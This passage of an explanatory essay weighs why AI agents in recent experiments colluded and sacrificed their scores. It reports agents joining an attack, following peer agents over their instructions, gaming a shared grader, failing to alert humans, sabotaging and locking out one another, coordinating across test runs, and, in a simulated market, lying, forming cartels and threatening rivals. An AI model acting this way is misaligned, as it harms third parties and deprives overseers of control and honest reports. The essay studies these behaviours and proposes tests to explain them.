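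Agreeableness might also help explain why no agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered doing so, and none that did. Avalon-M1's agents also stopped reporting in two scenarios, but they had an obvious way to report, whereas some of OpenAI's agents thought reporting was not their job or could not see how to do it.

Not every agent went along with the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack joined it, but a few left, including one that called it "clearly unethical". Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the group did not send the email.

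The agents may also have learned self-sacrifice from human writing, which is full of stories about people who die for their comrades. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the agents pressed each other into sacrifices "in a very human way". The agent that tried to delay its experiment finally cited "continuity and fairness" as reasons to keep its promise. But a model could use human language to describe a habit learned from a team reward, so its wording is weak evidence about where the habit came from.

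*Liquid intelligence* instead favors the explanation that these models have no firm boundary between themselves and others. Developers reward a model for producing text that leads to success, and the agent is only a temporary use of that model. An agent may therefore treat a message from another agent as part of its own work. The essay presents this explanation as unproven. It would be hard to distinguish from obedience, since in both cases the agent adopts goals it finds in its surroundings.

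These explanations could all be true. An impossible task could have led an agent to look for help, collaboration training could have made it turn to other agents, and a recruiter could then have persuaded it to give up its score.

### When Anthropic's agents fought

An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 seems to support the shared-reward hypothesis, because its agents worked against each other. Anthropic gave three copies of one model the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Over four hours, the agents came to believe that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. Some locked the others out altogether.

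The fighting among Anthropic's agents and the cooperation among OpenAI's are weak evidence that a shared reward makes agents cooperate. Only one of Anthropic's agents could finish its task as instructed, whereas OpenAI's agents all faced the same grader and could all use the same trick. The two companies also used different models, instructions and training. Anthropic has not disclosed its reward scheme either, so outsiders can't tell whether its models learned without a shared reward.

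The results also varied widely between Anthropic's models. Across 120 runs per model, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some runs the agents apologized, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. In others, Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their assigned task.

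Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission. Anderson cites the UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 finding that copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents similarly to OpenAI, and argues that confirming this would help show how readily different kinds of training produce such behaviour. If Anthropic used no shared reward and its agents still gave up points to help one another, the hypothesis would be much less plausible.

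### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about when an agent will give up its own score.

| Explanation | When the agent should give up its score |
|---|---|
| Shared reward in training | When the group gains more than the agent loses, even if nobody asks |
| Obedience | When another agent tells it to, even if the group gains little |
| Reward hacking | When its own score seems lost, or it expects to gain later |
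| Agreeableness | When anyone present asks, including a human or a stranger with another goal |
| Human text | When the situation resembles a human story of loyalty, even before any reinforcement learning |

A developer could test the first two explanations by varying the request and the group's benefit separately. If agents gave up their score in 60% of cases when a peer asked and 10% when nobody did, however much the group stood to gain, that would favour obedience. If the rate rose from 10% to 60% as the group's gain increased, with or without a request, that would favour a shared reward. The agents should be sure that their own scores are still safe, because the belief that they were already lost made the evidence from July hard to interpret.

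As a first step, researchers could use the existing records to separate the agents that believed they had already failed from those that still expected to pass, and count how many in each group volunteered before anyone approached them. If many agents that still expected to pass made unprompted sacrifices, that would be difficult to explain as obedience or reward hacking.

Only OpenAI can determine where the behaviour came from. It could say whether agents with separate tasks ever shared a reward, and it could test versions of the research model saved before and after collaboration training. If the earlier versions were just as willing to sacrifice themselves, that training could not be the source. If only the later versions were willing, OpenAI would still have to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practice working with other agents.

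### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stick to their original task and permissions even when peers try to persuade them otherwise. It is also expanding its use of graders that judge how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other changes include more training against harming third parties and thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during training.

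These measures deal most directly with obedience and reward hacking. As OpenAI describes them, none changes how agents that train together divide their reward. If a shared reward did create the willingness to sacrifice, teaching agents to distrust strangers might limit whom they sacrifice for without removing that willingness. An agent could still harm an outsider to help an authorized team.

Training agents to be wary of one another also has risks. Anderson reports that Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and, separately, to run a business. In a simulated market, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the two kinds of training, and the behaviour disappeared after Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.
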